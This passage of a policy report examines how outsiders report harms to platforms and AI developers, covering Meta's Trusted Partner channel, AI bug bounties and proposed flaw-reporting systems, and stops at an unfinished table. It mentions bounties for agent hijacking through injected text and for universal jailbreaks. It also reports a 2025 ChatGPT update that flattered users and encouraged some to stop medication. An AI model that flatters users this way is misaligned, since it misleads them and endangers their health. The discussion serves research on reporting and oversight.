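Outside Ukraine, the partners with the best experiences were those who contacted someone they knew at Meta. They messaged that person on WhatsApp or Signal instead of using the official channel, or copied them into the formal report. One partner in a high-profile country regularly got problems solved on the same day over Signal. In another case, a partner waited 12 days for an answer to an urgent report, then emailed Meta staff directly. Meta resolved the issue 40 days after the original report.

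Results therefore depended on who a partner's contact at Meta was. One partner's reports fared badly while Meta's contact for the country was someone from outside it who did not understand the issues. A new contact took over in 2022, asked questions over WhatsApp and chased the reports inside the company. Meta then replied much faster and acted on a much larger share of the reports. Another partner, who read about layoffs at Meta, thought of writing to Mark Zuckerberg to ask him not to fire their contact. Sometimes a contact got a decision reversed after the official channel had refused to act.

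These contacts often work in public policy, which also handles government relations. That worries partners whose reports concern the state or its allies, since the person helping them may also need to stay on good terms with that government. The problem extends beyond Meta. The Global Network Initiative's *RightsCon Session Report* (2025) summarises a closed meeting between civil society groups and trust-and-safety staff, who run day-to-day moderation and are based mainly in the United States and Europe, with a few in Singapore. The participants saw "missed opportunities" where groups from the Global Majority dealt only with public policy staff. Policy staff can forward a report, but trust-and-safety staff can explain what evidence would have made it easier to act on.

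Two partners told Internews that they had stopped submitting reports because Meta replied unreasonably slowly or not at all, and others said they reported less. One described using the channel often at first, in the hope that Meta would act, but hardly at all later. This supports the prediction that people stop reporting when nobody answers, although many partners kept reporting for years. Several partners saw reporting as a service to their community, and activists and journalists without access to the channel relied on them to pass on urgent problems.

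### Meta's reply

Meta took about 200 days to answer the questions that Internews sent in June 2022, and it left out the response rates and times. It blamed the pandemic for poor service between 2019 and 2021, when its review teams were short-staffed and prioritised the most dangerous content. It said it now expected to deal with most reports in one to five days, with complex cases taking longer. The channel received about 1,000 reports a month, and more than 50 people worked on the programme. Meta did not say how much of their time the programme took up, so outsiders could not tell whether that was enough staff for about 33 reports a day.

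In May 2023 Meta sent comments on Internews's draft, and Internews printed the comments in full. Meta objected that a "small sample" of partners could not give an accurate picture. It pointed out that the programme was only one of several routes, alongside a separate channel for human rights defenders and a helpline run by the digital-rights group Access Now. It also said that unclear reports slow reviews, which Internews accepted. As an example of listening to partners, Meta cited the in-app form, which it built after some groups warned that emailing reports was dangerous. One of the partners who had asked for the form told Internews that Meta consulted them only after it had a working prototype, and that five years later they barely used the form.

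Meta also asked whether any existing programme had the features Internews wanted. The question was fair, because partners thought Meta consulted them more actively than Google or Twitter did. Despite the complaints, Meta's programme may have been the best channel of its kind.

On transparency, Meta said data protection law prevented it from sharing information about action taken against other users. Internews replied that it had asked only for averages, which don't identify anyone. Meta published such averages less than two years later.

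### The Haitian police station and the new figures

Meta published the figures because of a video that a Facebook user posted in May 2023. It showed people trying to break into a Haitian police station cell that held a suspected gang member, and someone in it called for a lynching. A Trusted Partner reported the video 11 days after it went up, and Meta took another eight days to remove it.

The case went to the Oversight Board, an independent body that makes binding rulings on individual Meta posts and wider recommendations that Meta can decline. The Board agreed that the video broke the rule against inciting violence. But it decided that so much time had passed before Meta acted that the company should have left the video up as newsworthy. In December 2023 the Board recommended that Meta assess how quickly and effectively it responded to Trusted Partners.

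Meta's *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel*, updated in February 2025, gives the results. The last row of this table is calculated from Meta's rounded numbers.

| Measure | April to June 2022 | April to June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of content reported | Over 11,800 | Over 49,200 |
| Cases resolved within five days | 69% | 81% |
| Median time to a final response | 1.02 days | 0.87 days |
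| Pieces sent for policy review | Over 40 | Over 600 |
| Share sent for policy review | About 0.3% | About 1.2% |

Meta attributes the faster replies to better training, streamlined systems and new tools, and the growth in reports to the programme's expansion and the wars in Ukraine, Ethiopia and Gaza. Partners had asked for figures like these for years. They got them after a body with formal standing over Meta took up the question, as one would expect from Guston's account of accountability.

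### How both accounts can be true

A typical wait of about a day and partners' accounts of waiting for months can both be right, even though the Internews report that took 232 days falls within the first quarter in Meta's table.

Part of the difference may come from the sample. Internews could reach only groups it knew, and those with a grievance had more reason to take part. But groups that know a large international charity may also have better contacts at Meta than most partners, which would make the sample too favourable to Meta. A review of 24 partners chosen this way can show that very long waits happened in several countries, but not how common they were.

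A real improvement could also account for some of the gap. Meta's figures for 2024 cover a period after the review, and most of the interviewees thought that replies had become faster since 2021.

The most important explanation is the median, the middle value when all the waiting times are put in order. Suppose ten reports take 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1, 3, 30, 90 and 232 days. The median is one day, and would still be one day if the slowest reply took 2,000 days. Meta resolves 70% of the reports within five days. Both figures almost exactly match Meta's for 2022, yet three reports take at least 30 days and the average wait is 36 days.

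One partner told Internews that most of their reports now got a response within five days, while about 20% got one only after weeks or not at all. By Meta's figure for 2024, 19% of cases were still unresolved after five days. Meta and its partners may therefore have been describing much the same service, with Meta reporting the typical case and the partners describing the cases that went wrong.

The share of cases that took longer than five days fell from 31% to 19%, but partners reported about four times as much content. If the average case contained the same number of posts in both years, the number of slow cases rose to about two and a half times the earlier figure.

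How Meta treats unanswered reports could also affect the median response time. Meta measures from when it receives a case until it sends a final response, and it does not explain how it counts cases that never get one. Suppose partners send 100 reports and Meta never answers 20. If Meta leaves those out, the median covers only the other 80, so about 40 of the original 100 were answered within the median time. A partner reading that figure would think half of all reports were. Reports from unapproved email addresses could not count, since Meta never received them. It is also unclear whether the statistics include messages sent over Signal.

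Partners that report often also dominate any figure based on cases. Internews found that a small number of groups sent a large share of the reports. If one group sends 100 reports a month and gets quick answers, while another sends two a year and waits six months for each, the average response time will mostly reflect the first group's experience. If the second group gives up reporting, the average will improve slightly.

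Meta breaks its figures down by region and reports gains there too, but the regions are continents or nearly so. It groups Ukraine with France under "Europe" and Ethiopia with Morocco under "Africa", so even a good regional figure could hide a country where partners wait for months.

The slow cases are also unlikely to be random, since Meta told Internews that reports take longer when they need several teams or deeper knowledge of the context. The programme exists to catch harms that are hard to assess in this way. A coded death threat in a language few reviewers know may wait longer than a slur on a standard list. Figures for the slowest 5% of cases, the share that got no answer and the waiting times in each country would settle most of the disagreement. Internews asked Meta to set and publish targets for the maximum wait as well as the average.

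### From one post to a rule

The row on policy review is the most useful one in Meta's table for an AI developer. Meta can handle most reports by checking whether a post breaks an existing rule and removing it if it does, which stops the post from spreading even if nothing else changes. An AI developer usually has nothing equivalent to remove. Deleting a bad Tigrinya translation from one patient's phone doesn't help the next patient, so the report helps others only if the developer uses it to prevent similar errors.

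In 2024 about one in 80 pieces of content flagged by partners went to the people who could change Meta's rules, up from about one in 300 two years earlier. Meta takes the increase as evidence that partners have become better at finding new and difficult harms. It could also mean that staff refer more cases upwards, or that wars in new places raised questions the rules had not covered.

These figures show only roughly how often a report leads to wider change. Some referrals to the policy team are about whether a single post is dangerous, and Meta does not publish how many led to a new or revised rule. Some reports also have wider effects in other ways, since Meta collects hashtags from partners and uses their tips to find networks of accounts. Still, a developer that copied the programme and achieved the same rates would answer many people quickly and learn something general from about 1%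 of their reports.

Trusted Partners' warnings sometimes have a considerable effect beyond the individual posts they flag. Meta's human rights report for 2025 gives one example (Meta, 2026). As the M23 armed group seized territory in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, partners warned of growing violence between communities. Meta designated the situation a crisis under its internal protocol. It then reviewed the keywords it used to detect dangerous posts, applied a policy for temporary high-risk locations, and asked partners which false claims it should remove on sight. Meta had been monitoring the conflict since 2021 and knew about the general danger, but it says that the partners' warnings led to the designation and that their advice improved detection of posts nobody had reported individually.

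### The programme since 2025

Meta says that in 2025 it removed more than 60,000 pieces of content because of partners' reports, and that partners provided information in more than 20 countries and regions, including Sudan, Haiti, Kenya and Indonesia. If partners had kept reporting at the rate of mid-2024, they would have sent in nearly 200,000 pieces over the year, and Meta would have removed about 30%, but the volume may have changed. Meta did not necessarily reject the rest, since partners also use reports to ask it to restore hijacked accounts or posts it removed by mistake. The human rights report gives no response times for 2025.

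Meta has come to depend more on reports from outside. In January 2025 it loosened its rules on hateful conduct and limited its automated systems mainly to illegal content and severe violations. For less serious violations, it now waits for a user to complain. Regulators in Southeast Asia later objected to xAI's reliance on user complaints for its chatbot, Grok. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, by the civil society network APC, says that Meta announced 8,000 job cuts in May 2026, including on teams that deal with harmful content. In June, reports emerged of a plan to hand 90% of content moderation to AI. AI might clear simple cases faster and leave people more time for difficult ones. But the partner channel depends on the escalations team and the regional staff whom partners message, so it will be weaker if the cuts reach them.

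The partners have also lost funding. *USAID files show Biden admin involvement with social media companies* (King, 2026) reports that the Trump administration cut 83% of USAID's programmes after January 2025. USAID had helped fund the most active reporters in the Internews review. A group that loses its monitoring project may remain a Trusted Partner but have nobody left to look for dangerous posts.

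Contact with a platform can also become a political liability. In November 2026 the administration published about 250 USAID files as evidence that the agency had promoted censorship and a "radical agenda". According to King, they include emails with Facebook staff about removing content that involved threats to a partner agency in Libya and to people working on a programme in Sudan. Samantha Power, who ran the agency under President Biden, called the files "cherry-picked" (Radcliffe, 2026, *Trump takes victory lap after USAID files released*). A local group that asks an American company to take down a threat now has to consider how the request might look if someone publishes it. Some partners already risked reprisals from their own governments or from armed groups.

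### Flaggers with a legal status

Meta can change or close its programme at any time. By contrast, Article 22 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give priority to notices from approved organisations, called trusted flaggers, and to decide on them without undue delay. An organisation applies to the regulator in the EU member state where it is established, and must show expertise in detecting illegal content, independence from online platforms, and care and objectivity in its work. Once approved, it must publish a report on its notices at least once a year.

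This removes one source of capture, because the platform no longer chooses who may report. It also gives flaggers a legal basis to complain when the platform doesn't respond. But the right covers illegal content, whereas Trusted Partners mostly report breaches of Meta's own rules. For example, a false rumour that could get someone killed in Ethiopia may not be illegal anywhere in Europe.

The requirement to be established in a member state also excludes most organisations in the Global South. In its *Principles for a Human Rights-Centered Application of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the DSA Human Rights Alliance worries that platforms will attend to flaggers with legal status and neglect their older partnerships with everyone else. The Alliance, a coalition that includes groups from Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, wants the law to complement those partnerships. A group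 in Nairobi could pass its evidence to a European flagger, but this would add another step before the evidence reaches the platform. The Alliance asks regulators to investigate how often platforms act on such notices.

The Alliance also warns that a duty to act fast can produce careless decisions, and that civil society groups that take on the role may face campaigns against them. It opposes giving the status to police forces. Governments elsewhere may copy the European law, and in a country without independent courts, a police force with priority access could use that access to get critics' posts removed.

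### Reporting a model's answer

Meta is both a frontier developer and a social media company, so it already has a queue, escalation staff and a network of local experts that could in principle handle complaints about its AI. But the channel is still designed for reporting social media content. Partners send links to content on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta's open-ended list of examples includes photos, videos, accounts, pages and groups but does not mention answers from its AI assistant.

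Adding a category to the form would not be enough, because most partners find harms by monitoring public pages. Internews' interviewees had often seen the posts they reported spreading for days. A chatbot usually answers one person in private, so a monitoring group won't see the answer unless that person recognises the problem and tells the group. A group monitoring Facebook in Tigrinya could go a year without seeing any of the bad translations on patients' phones.

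## OpenAI's bug bounties and the reports they exclude

In a bug bounty, a company publishes a list of the flaws it wants to hear about and pays outsiders who report them. These outsiders don't have to be chosen partners, and they can test a product privately instead of waiting for harm to appear in public. Software companies have long used bounties to find security holes. OpenAI now runs three bounty programmes, but it designed none of them for an error like the Tigrinya one.

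### How a bounty works

A bug bounty's scope is the list of products and flaws that qualify for a reward. Under Google's general reward rules, for example, a qualifying flaw usually affects the confidentiality or integrity of users' data.

The reporter must show that the flaw is real, normally with a proof of concept, which gives the company's engineers steps to reproduce it. Anthropic pays nothing if the report is too vague for the flaw to be reproduced. It pays only the first person to report a flaw, and pays only once for several flaws with the same underlying cause.

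Staff at the company, or at the platform that hosts the bounty, then discard reports outside the scope and rank the rest by severity. Soon after OpenAI opened its first bounty, about 75% of submissions got a decision within three hours, according to platform data that SC Media reported.

Payment depends on the flaw's severity and often on the report's quality. Under Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, a critical code-injection flaw in the company's AI assistant earns $30,000 with a high-quality report and $10,000 with a low-quality one.

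The disclosure terms of OpenAI's first bug bounty forbade researchers to publish what they had submitted. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, called this "shortsighted" in TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*, because the public should know about dangerous flaws that a company chooses not to fix. Secrecy can make sense for a security hole, since it gives the company time to fix the hole before criminals find it. A medical mistranslation involves no attacker, so secrecy doesn't have that benefit, and a charity that found one would want to warn other clinics the same day.

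### OpenAI's three programmes

On 11 April 2023, OpenAI launched a security bounty hosted by the platform Bugcrowd, with rewards from $200 to $20,000 (OpenAI, 2023). The rules excluded reports about the content of prompts and responses unless that content had a verifiable effect on security. OpenAI explained, as TechTarget reported, that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often take substantial research to address. It asked people to report these issues through a separate form so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model.

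By March 2026 the programme had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine. On 25 March, OpenAI (2026) added a public Safety Bug Bounty for risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities. It covers three areas:

- **Agent risks.** An agent is an AI product that takes actions for its user, such as browsing websites. OpenAI pays for attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The attack must work at least 50% of the time. Other harmful actions by OpenAI's agents can also qualify if the harm is plausible and material.
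- **Proprietary information.** This covers model outputs that reveal proprietary information related to reasoning, and flaws that expose other company secrets.
- **Account and platform integrity.** Examples are ways to get round controls on automated use, manipulate the signals that make an account look trustworthy, or evade a ban.

Leaked company secrets and evaded bans hurt OpenAI at least as directly as they hurt its users. Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards, are out of scope. OpenAI may still reward flaws outside the three areas, case by case, if researchers identify "direct paths to user harm and actionable, discrete remediation steps".

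The biology bounty does pay for jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all ten of the company's biological and chemical safety questions. In July 2026, the company made the bounty a standing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants give their affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement.

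| Programme | What earns a reward | Top reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Security vulnerabilities in OpenAI's products | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | The public |
| Safety | Agent risks, leaked company information, weak account controls, and other flaws case by case | $7,500 | The public |
| Biology | A universal jailbreak past the biology safeguards | $50,000 | Accepted applicants |

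The safety figure comes from SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The security figures date from November 2026, when OpenAI more than quadrupled its typical rewards for medium, high and critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

These amounts don't directly measure how much OpenAI cares about each kind of harm. Security holes are expensive partly because criminals and governments also buy them, and a universal jailbreak may take a skilled team weeks to find. OpenAI pays nothing for reports of Tigrinya translation errors, and no other buyers are competing for them and pushing up the price.

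### The insecticide error under the safety rules

Whether a mistranslation qualifies for a bounty might depend on which product sends it. Suppose the charity's messaging service runs on an OpenAI model, and the model translates "antibiotics" as "insecticide", as Google Translate did. The error doesn't expose secrets or bypass account controls, and it isn't an agent risk because the service is not one of OpenAI's agents. But if a clinician had asked an OpenAI agent to translate and send the note, the charity could argue that the agent had taken a harmful action.

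The exclusion of jailbreaks does not apply, since the clinician was using the model as intended, so only the case-by-case clause remains. The path to harm is arguably direct, because a patient who thinks the tablets are insecticide may stop taking them. An OpenAI reviewer could reply that the path is indirect, because the charity sent out a medical translation that nobody had checked.

The requirement for a discrete fix is harder to meet. A glossary entry for "antibiotics" would qualify but leave the other medical errors in place. Adding Tigrinya medical vocabulary to the training data is a project rather than a discrete step. The charity is most likely to be paid if it reports one word and proposes a patch for it, so the rule discourages it from tracing the error to a class of failures.

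The top reward also requires the problem to be consistently reproducible. The insecticide error would qualify, but rarer errors might not. Suppose a service sends 20,000 translated discharge notes a year and the model makes a dangerous mistake at random in 2% of them. About 400 patients would get bad instructions, but an engineer who repeated one of the requests would usually see a correct translation. The 50% threshold formally applies only to hijacked agents, but a reviewer who tries a request three times and sees nothing wrong is likely to close the report.

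Judging by the published terms, a reviewer would probably reject the charity's report at triage, either as an ordinary wrong answer or because it had no discrete fix, though OpenAI could decide otherwise. SecurityWeek reports that the rules also cover design and implementation issues that could lead to material harm, which the charity could cite in its favour. The rules leave reward decisions to OpenAI's discretion.

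### Should wrong answers be in scope?

OpenAI's 2023 reasons for excluding model outputs are fairly good. An engineer can often close a security hole by changing some code, then rerun the attack to check that it fails. A mistranslation comes from what the model learned in training, and retraining it to correct one answer may alter others.

Volume is another problem. When OpenAI announced the first bounty, a user on its community forum asked in the thread *OpenAI is now offering a Bug Bounty Program* whether historical and biographical inaccuracies counted as bugs, since "almost every query produces those". Models have become far more accurate since 2023, but they have many more users. The security bounty has rewarded about one flaw every two or three days, whereas a bounty for any wrong answer could attract thousands of reports a day, many from people using one model to hunt for mistakes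 in another. A good report about Tigrinya could easily get lost among them. Anthropic already reserves the right to close false or theoretical reports written by AI.

Developers also accept reports they won't pay for, which helps reports reach them but does little to encourage anyone to look for harms. OpenAI raised its security rewards to encourage independent researchers to find vulnerabilities, so it evidently expects money to direct their effort. A clinician who reads Tigrinya has other paid work and would get no reward for spending an evening checking a chatbot's discharge notes. The developer's choice of scope therefore determines what people who test for money look for, and leaves other harms to volunteers or people with other funding, such as the academics who found the insecticide error.

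The biology bounty also weakens the argument about discrete bugs. A jailbreak is also a fault in a model's behaviour, and fixing it may take research. OpenAI made it suitable for a bounty by writing the test in advance, with ten questions and a clear definition of success. It could do something similar for medical translation, for instance by paying the first team to show dangerous errors in 20 out of 200 physician-checked sentences in a language that ChatGPT supports. Few people could meet that standard, so OpenAI would not be overwhelmed with submissions.

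Such a bounty might still be poor value. For about the same money, OpenAI could hire Tigrinya-speaking clinicians to test a representative sample, which would give an error rate instead of a collection of individual mistakes. For a weakness this well known, hiring the clinicians is probably better. A bounty would be more useful for harms that nobody at the company has thought of, but these are also the hardest to write into its scope.

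### Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

Switching to another supplier would help the charity little, because the main public bug bounties at Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also exclude ordinary wrong answers. The companies do accept reports of them by other routes.

| Company | Does the bounty pay for wrong answers? | Where to report them | Bias and language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No; hallucinations and harmful content are out of scope | A dedicated email address | No category for either |
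| Google | No; content issues are out of scope | Reporting tools inside each product | Left to the same reporting tools |
| Microsoft | No; content issues typically earn nothing | Its security portal, under "AI derived harm" | A "Fairness" category that includes reduced quality of service |

Anthropic promises to acknowledge bounty submissions within three business days, but it sets no separate deadline for replying to emails about model behaviour. Like OpenAI, it has made an exception for catastrophic misuse. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks that could help someone misuse the model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear purposes.

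Google's AI bounty, launched in October 2025, pays up to $20,000 for attacks such as altering a victim's account, or up to $30,000 for outstanding reports, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Google does not think a reward programme suits content issues. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* says that reports about content should include the model used, the context and other metadata. A button inside the product can collect some of this automatically, but a patient who receives the output in a charity's text message can't use it.

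Microsoft comes closest to covering the insecticide error. In its classification of AI flaws, it defines unfairness to include "reduced quality of service for individuals based on demographic characteristics". That arguably covers Tigrinya speakers, though the definition doesn't mention language. The category for false information fits less well, because it requires an intent to deceive. Microsoft welcomes reports of societal harm and says they help shape its standards, but it doesn't rate the severity of content issues and only decides whether to investigate them. A fatal mistranslation and a mildly unfair answer could therefore enter the queue with the same label. For a live hacking event in early 2026, Microsoft listed content that appears "inaccurate, factually incorrect, or offensive" among the issues that typically earn no reward.

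The bounty industry has terms for this sort of harm. Bugcrowd, which hosts OpenAI's security and safety bounties, added several kinds of bias to its standard list of flaws. One is representation bias, in which training data has nothing, or too little, about a group that the model "intends to serve". That describes the gap in Tigrinya medical vocabulary well, but a developer could reply that it never intended to serve Tigrinya speakers. Bugcrowd's clients also choose which categories to pay for.

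Reporting can also be harder when a vulnerability involves more than one company. Microsoft's Copilot rules direct people who find vulnerabilities in an OpenAI model to OpenAI, whose safety bounty might reject the report. Until May 2026, Anthropic (2026) asked anyone who found a vulnerability affecting several AI services to report it separately to each company, so a charity that found the same fault in four suppliers' services would have had to write four reports.

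### Who can take part

Anthropic's bounty excludes anyone on a US sanctions list and anyone living in a country that "has been sanctioned by the United States Government". In 2021 the United States imposed sanctions on Eritrea's army and ruling party over the war in Tigray, but did not ban dealings with the country as a whole. A Tigrinya-speaking nurse in Asmara could not easily tell whether the rule applies. Anthropic's promise not to sue researchers depends on the same conditions as the reward. Bugcrowd and HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's bounty, are based in the United States and must also follow its sanctions law.

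Language is a barrier even for people who write good English. Anthropic lists English as its preferred language for security reports, and a charity could write its report in English, but the evidence of a translation error is in Tigrinya. An engineer can reproduce the output in seconds and still not know that it is wrong, unless the charity attaches a physician's translation.

To collect the money, winners need a way to receive dollars from abroad and whatever identity and tax documents the platform requires. Collecting it is harder in countries with few international payment services. Reporters who give up the reward can avoid some of the paperwork, since OpenAI has also accepted security reports by direct email.

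People in the Global South still take part in bug bounties. Indian researchers have long been among the most active on the big platforms, and $7,500 buys much more in Bangalore than in San Francisco. But these researchers are mostly security specialists, and they look for the problems that bounties pay for. Nurses, farmers' advisers and interpreters are more likely to notice deployment harms, but few of them have written a proof of concept.

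### Twitter's bounty for bias

In the summer of 2021, Twitter ran a short contest that paid for evidence of social harm from the software that cropped photographs for previews. Users had complained that it favoured white faces over Black ones. Twitter published the code and offered a first prize of $3,500. Entrants had to demonstrate a harm and explain whom it affected, but they did not have to break into an account. The judges considered how serious the harm was and how many people might suffer from it.

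Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland, won by altering artificial faces and showing that the software favoured slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned versions. Roya Pakzad, founder of the human rights organisation Taraaz, took third prize by testing memes with text in two scripts. The bounty, which included social harm in its scope, revealed within days that the software tended to keep the English text in the preview and crop out the Arabic script.

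The contest was easier to run than one for a frontier model would be. The software did a single job, anyone could download it, and a biased crop is visible to people who can't read the text. Twitter also had little to lose from the findings, because it had already stopped cropping most photos in its phone apps. In November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company, it laid off most of the team that had organised the contest.

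## Proposals for shared flaw reports and pooled user reports

Each company sets the scope of its own bounty, and someone who finds a flaw in several companies' models usually has to report it to each of them. Researchers have proposed two remedies: a shared centre that could pass one standard report to every affected company, and a pool of many small user complaints that could together reveal a pattern no single complaint would prove.

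### The proposal for a shared report

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, set out the first idea. The paper has 34 authors from software security, machine learning, law, social science and policy. They argue that the reporting of flaws in general-purpose AI lags far behind software security, and they want three changes:

1. People who find flaws should use a standard report form and follow agreed rules when they test.
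2. Each developer should run a disclosure programme with a broad scope and a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith.
3. A Disclosure Coordination Center should receive the reports and pass each one to everybody who could do something about the flaw.

A safe harbour could protect a health charity that tests a model for errors. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, a summary by Longpre and Appel, two of the paper's authors, notes that a developer's terms of service may prohibit "automatic data collection". To find out how often the model gets "antibiotics" wrong in Tigrinya, the charity might write a script that sends it hundreds of test sentences. If the developer treated this as a breach and closed the account, patients would lose their messaging service. Under a safe harbour, the charity could run the test safely as long as it followed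 the published rules.

The centre would send reports to suppliers of training data, model developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies, and eventually to the public. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how recipients could subscribe to tags. Meta might follow the tag for its model Llama 3.3, and a government agency might follow the tag for cybersecurity. A health ministry could presumably follow medical reports in its country's languages.

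### The form, filled in by a small deployer

Longpre and Appel list what a flaw report should contain. The entries below are invented, for a charity whose model makes the insecticide error.

| Field | What the charity might write |
|---|---|
| System | The model's name and version, reached through the developer's programming interface, with the charity's instructions attached |
| Time | 3 March, 09:40 to 11:15, East Africa Time |
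| Description | In Tigrinya discharge notes, "antibiotics" becomes the word for insecticide |
| How to reproduce it | The exact requests and outputs, with a physician's translation of each output back into English |
| How often it happens | In 47 of 50 sentences containing "antibiotics"; dangerous errors also in 14 of 200 other medical sentences |
| Policy violated | None in writing, but a translation should not turn a medicine into a poison |
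| Tags | Medical, translation, Tigrinya, physical harm |

The row on frequency helps the report through triage the most. A model's answers vary, so an engineer who repeats one request and sees a correct translation might close the report. That's harder to justify when the charity has counted 47 failures in 50 attempts. The 14 other errors also point to a wider gap in medical vocabulary, which a single screenshot wouldn't show. But to fill in this row, a physician has to read 250 translations, which takes more than four hours at a minute each.

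The policy field suits jailbreaks better than mistranslations, since most usage policies restrict what users may do. The researchers allow for this by defining a flaw as something that permits violation of an "explicit or implicit" policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, so the charity can report the error without finding a rule that the developer has broken.

### When several models share a flaw

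Ruth Appel explains in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) that a flaw in one AI system may also occur in others with similar training data or a similar design. For example, a jailbreak prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat another's. If the finder tells only one developer, the others remain exposed. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that filling in the forms to report a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

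Language failures carry over less reliably from one model to another. Developers have little Tigrinya medical text to train on, so a word missing from one model's vocabulary may well be missing from another's. Yet in Bansal and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 supported Tigrinya and small models from two rival developers did not. A developer that receives the charity's report about a rival's model therefore has a reason to test its own, but no proof that its model has the same fault. The test would take little work because the report already contains the test sentences and the wrong word to look for.

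Whether a flaw transfers to other models also affects when a reporter should publish it. If a jailbreak works on six models and only one developer has fixed it, publishing it could help criminals attack the other five. The centre would therefore set a period of secrecy for jailbreaks like this, but a mistranslation can be published without delay.

But the other clinics that need a warning may be hard to find. Longpre and Appel acknowledge that companies often build models into products without the public knowing, so it is hard to list everyone who should get a report. The centre could reach the big developers with a short mailing list, but it might never learn that a second charity uses the same model in the next district.

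### What researchers have built since

In 2026 some of the same researchers released a reporting website, FLARE-AI. Their paper, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), first compares 12 existing or proposed reporting systems. The forms ranged from 7 fields to 53, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. To identify the model, most forms asked for little more than its name, although developers also need to know the version and how the person accessed it. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, so a nurse is unlikely to know about them.

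A FLARE-AI user first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already happened, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. The site refuses reports involving such material and directs them to the proper authorities. If the insecticide error had already harmed a patient, the charity would answer yes, no and no. It would then fill in at least six fields, or up to 30 if it had the evidence. The site produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and it suggests who should receive the file based on the model and the type of harm.

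Delivery was the least finished part. When the site opened on 1 July 2026, it could send reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to take them, according to Zhu and colleagues. Reporters could download the file and email it to the others. The design also lets recipients send reporters status updates, which would help with the answer step if developers chose to send them.

The form's builders consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, mainly in North America and Europe, which they name as a limitation. They watched security researchers file reports with early versions of the form. They based its list of flaws on one from OWASP, a software-security organisation, so a nurse reporting a bad translation may find no obvious category for it. But the form asks separately about severity for individuals and for society, which suits a mistake that looks small in any one conversation but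 occurs in thousands.

In June 2026 three members of the US House of Representatives introduced the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) support voluntary reporting and set up a national database of flaws. The bill would not oblige developers to fix any flaws. Some of the FLARE-AI group advised on it, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) defines a flaw in terms that closely follow the group's. The amendment's definition requires neither malicious intent nor actual harm, so the Tigrinya error would count. The sponsors have a narrower purpose. The announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Deborah Ross describes a programme through which AI developers can disclose vulnerabilities in their own models.

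### Pooling complaints that prove little alone

A flaw report needs evidence that most patients cannot provide. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose a system that requires much less. Anyone affected by a particular AI system could report an experience that seemed wrong. A patient, for example, might say only that the message about the tablets looked strange. An administrator would pool the reports over time and look for patterns, with a plan already in place for responding to a serious one.

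Their model is the US reporting system for suspected side effects of vaccines. One case of heart inflammation after a Covid-19 vaccination proves little, because people also develop the condition for other reasons. Investigators therefore compare the number of reports with the number of cases they would expect without vaccination. Doctors noticed the first cases, and later analysis of the pooled reports showed that the extra risk was mainly among younger men.

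The same reasoning could work for translations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that patients flag 3 in every 1,000 medical messages in most languages, but one week they flag 12 out of 1,000 in Tigrinya. If the Tigrinya messages were no worse than the others, and patients were equally ready to complain, a count that high would occur by chance in about one week in 14,000. The 12 flags together would therefore be a good reason to check the translations, even though no single flag shows that the model made a mistake.

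The administrator also has to allow for coincidences. If it compares 100 languages every week, a result with a one-in-100 probability will turn up about once a week even when nothing is wrong. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend statistical methods designed for reports that keep arriving.

They use ChatGPT to show what can happen without such a system. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users. People complained online that it validated conspiracy theories and encouraged users to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. Nobody had organised these complaints, but likes and reposts on Twitter partly pooled them by showing that many people had the same problem.

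The complaints worked because they attracted so much attention. The flaw affected users everywhere, and the chatbot's replies were often funny or shocking enough to share. OpenAI could also fix the flaw easily by restoring the previous version. Dai and colleagues contrast this with Reddit threads from about the same time where people described relatives developing spiritual delusions after long conversations with ChatGPT. Those accounts reached national magazines but had produced no comparable response when the paper appeared in June 2025. This problem was probably harder to fix, and Reddit posts read more like individual stories than evidence of a pattern.

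A Tigrinya mistranslation is even less likely to attract attention this way. Few people outside the region can read Tigrinya, and earlier versions of the model may never have got the word right. The uproar over ChatGPT also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to act, whereas a pooled report about Tigrinya might supply only information.

### Why the country with more harm can send fewer reports

Pooled reports can also mislead. The number of reports from a country is roughly:

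reports = users × harm rate × reporting rate

In this example, the harm rate is the share of users harmed, and the reporting rate is the share of harmed users who report the harm. All the figures are invented.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
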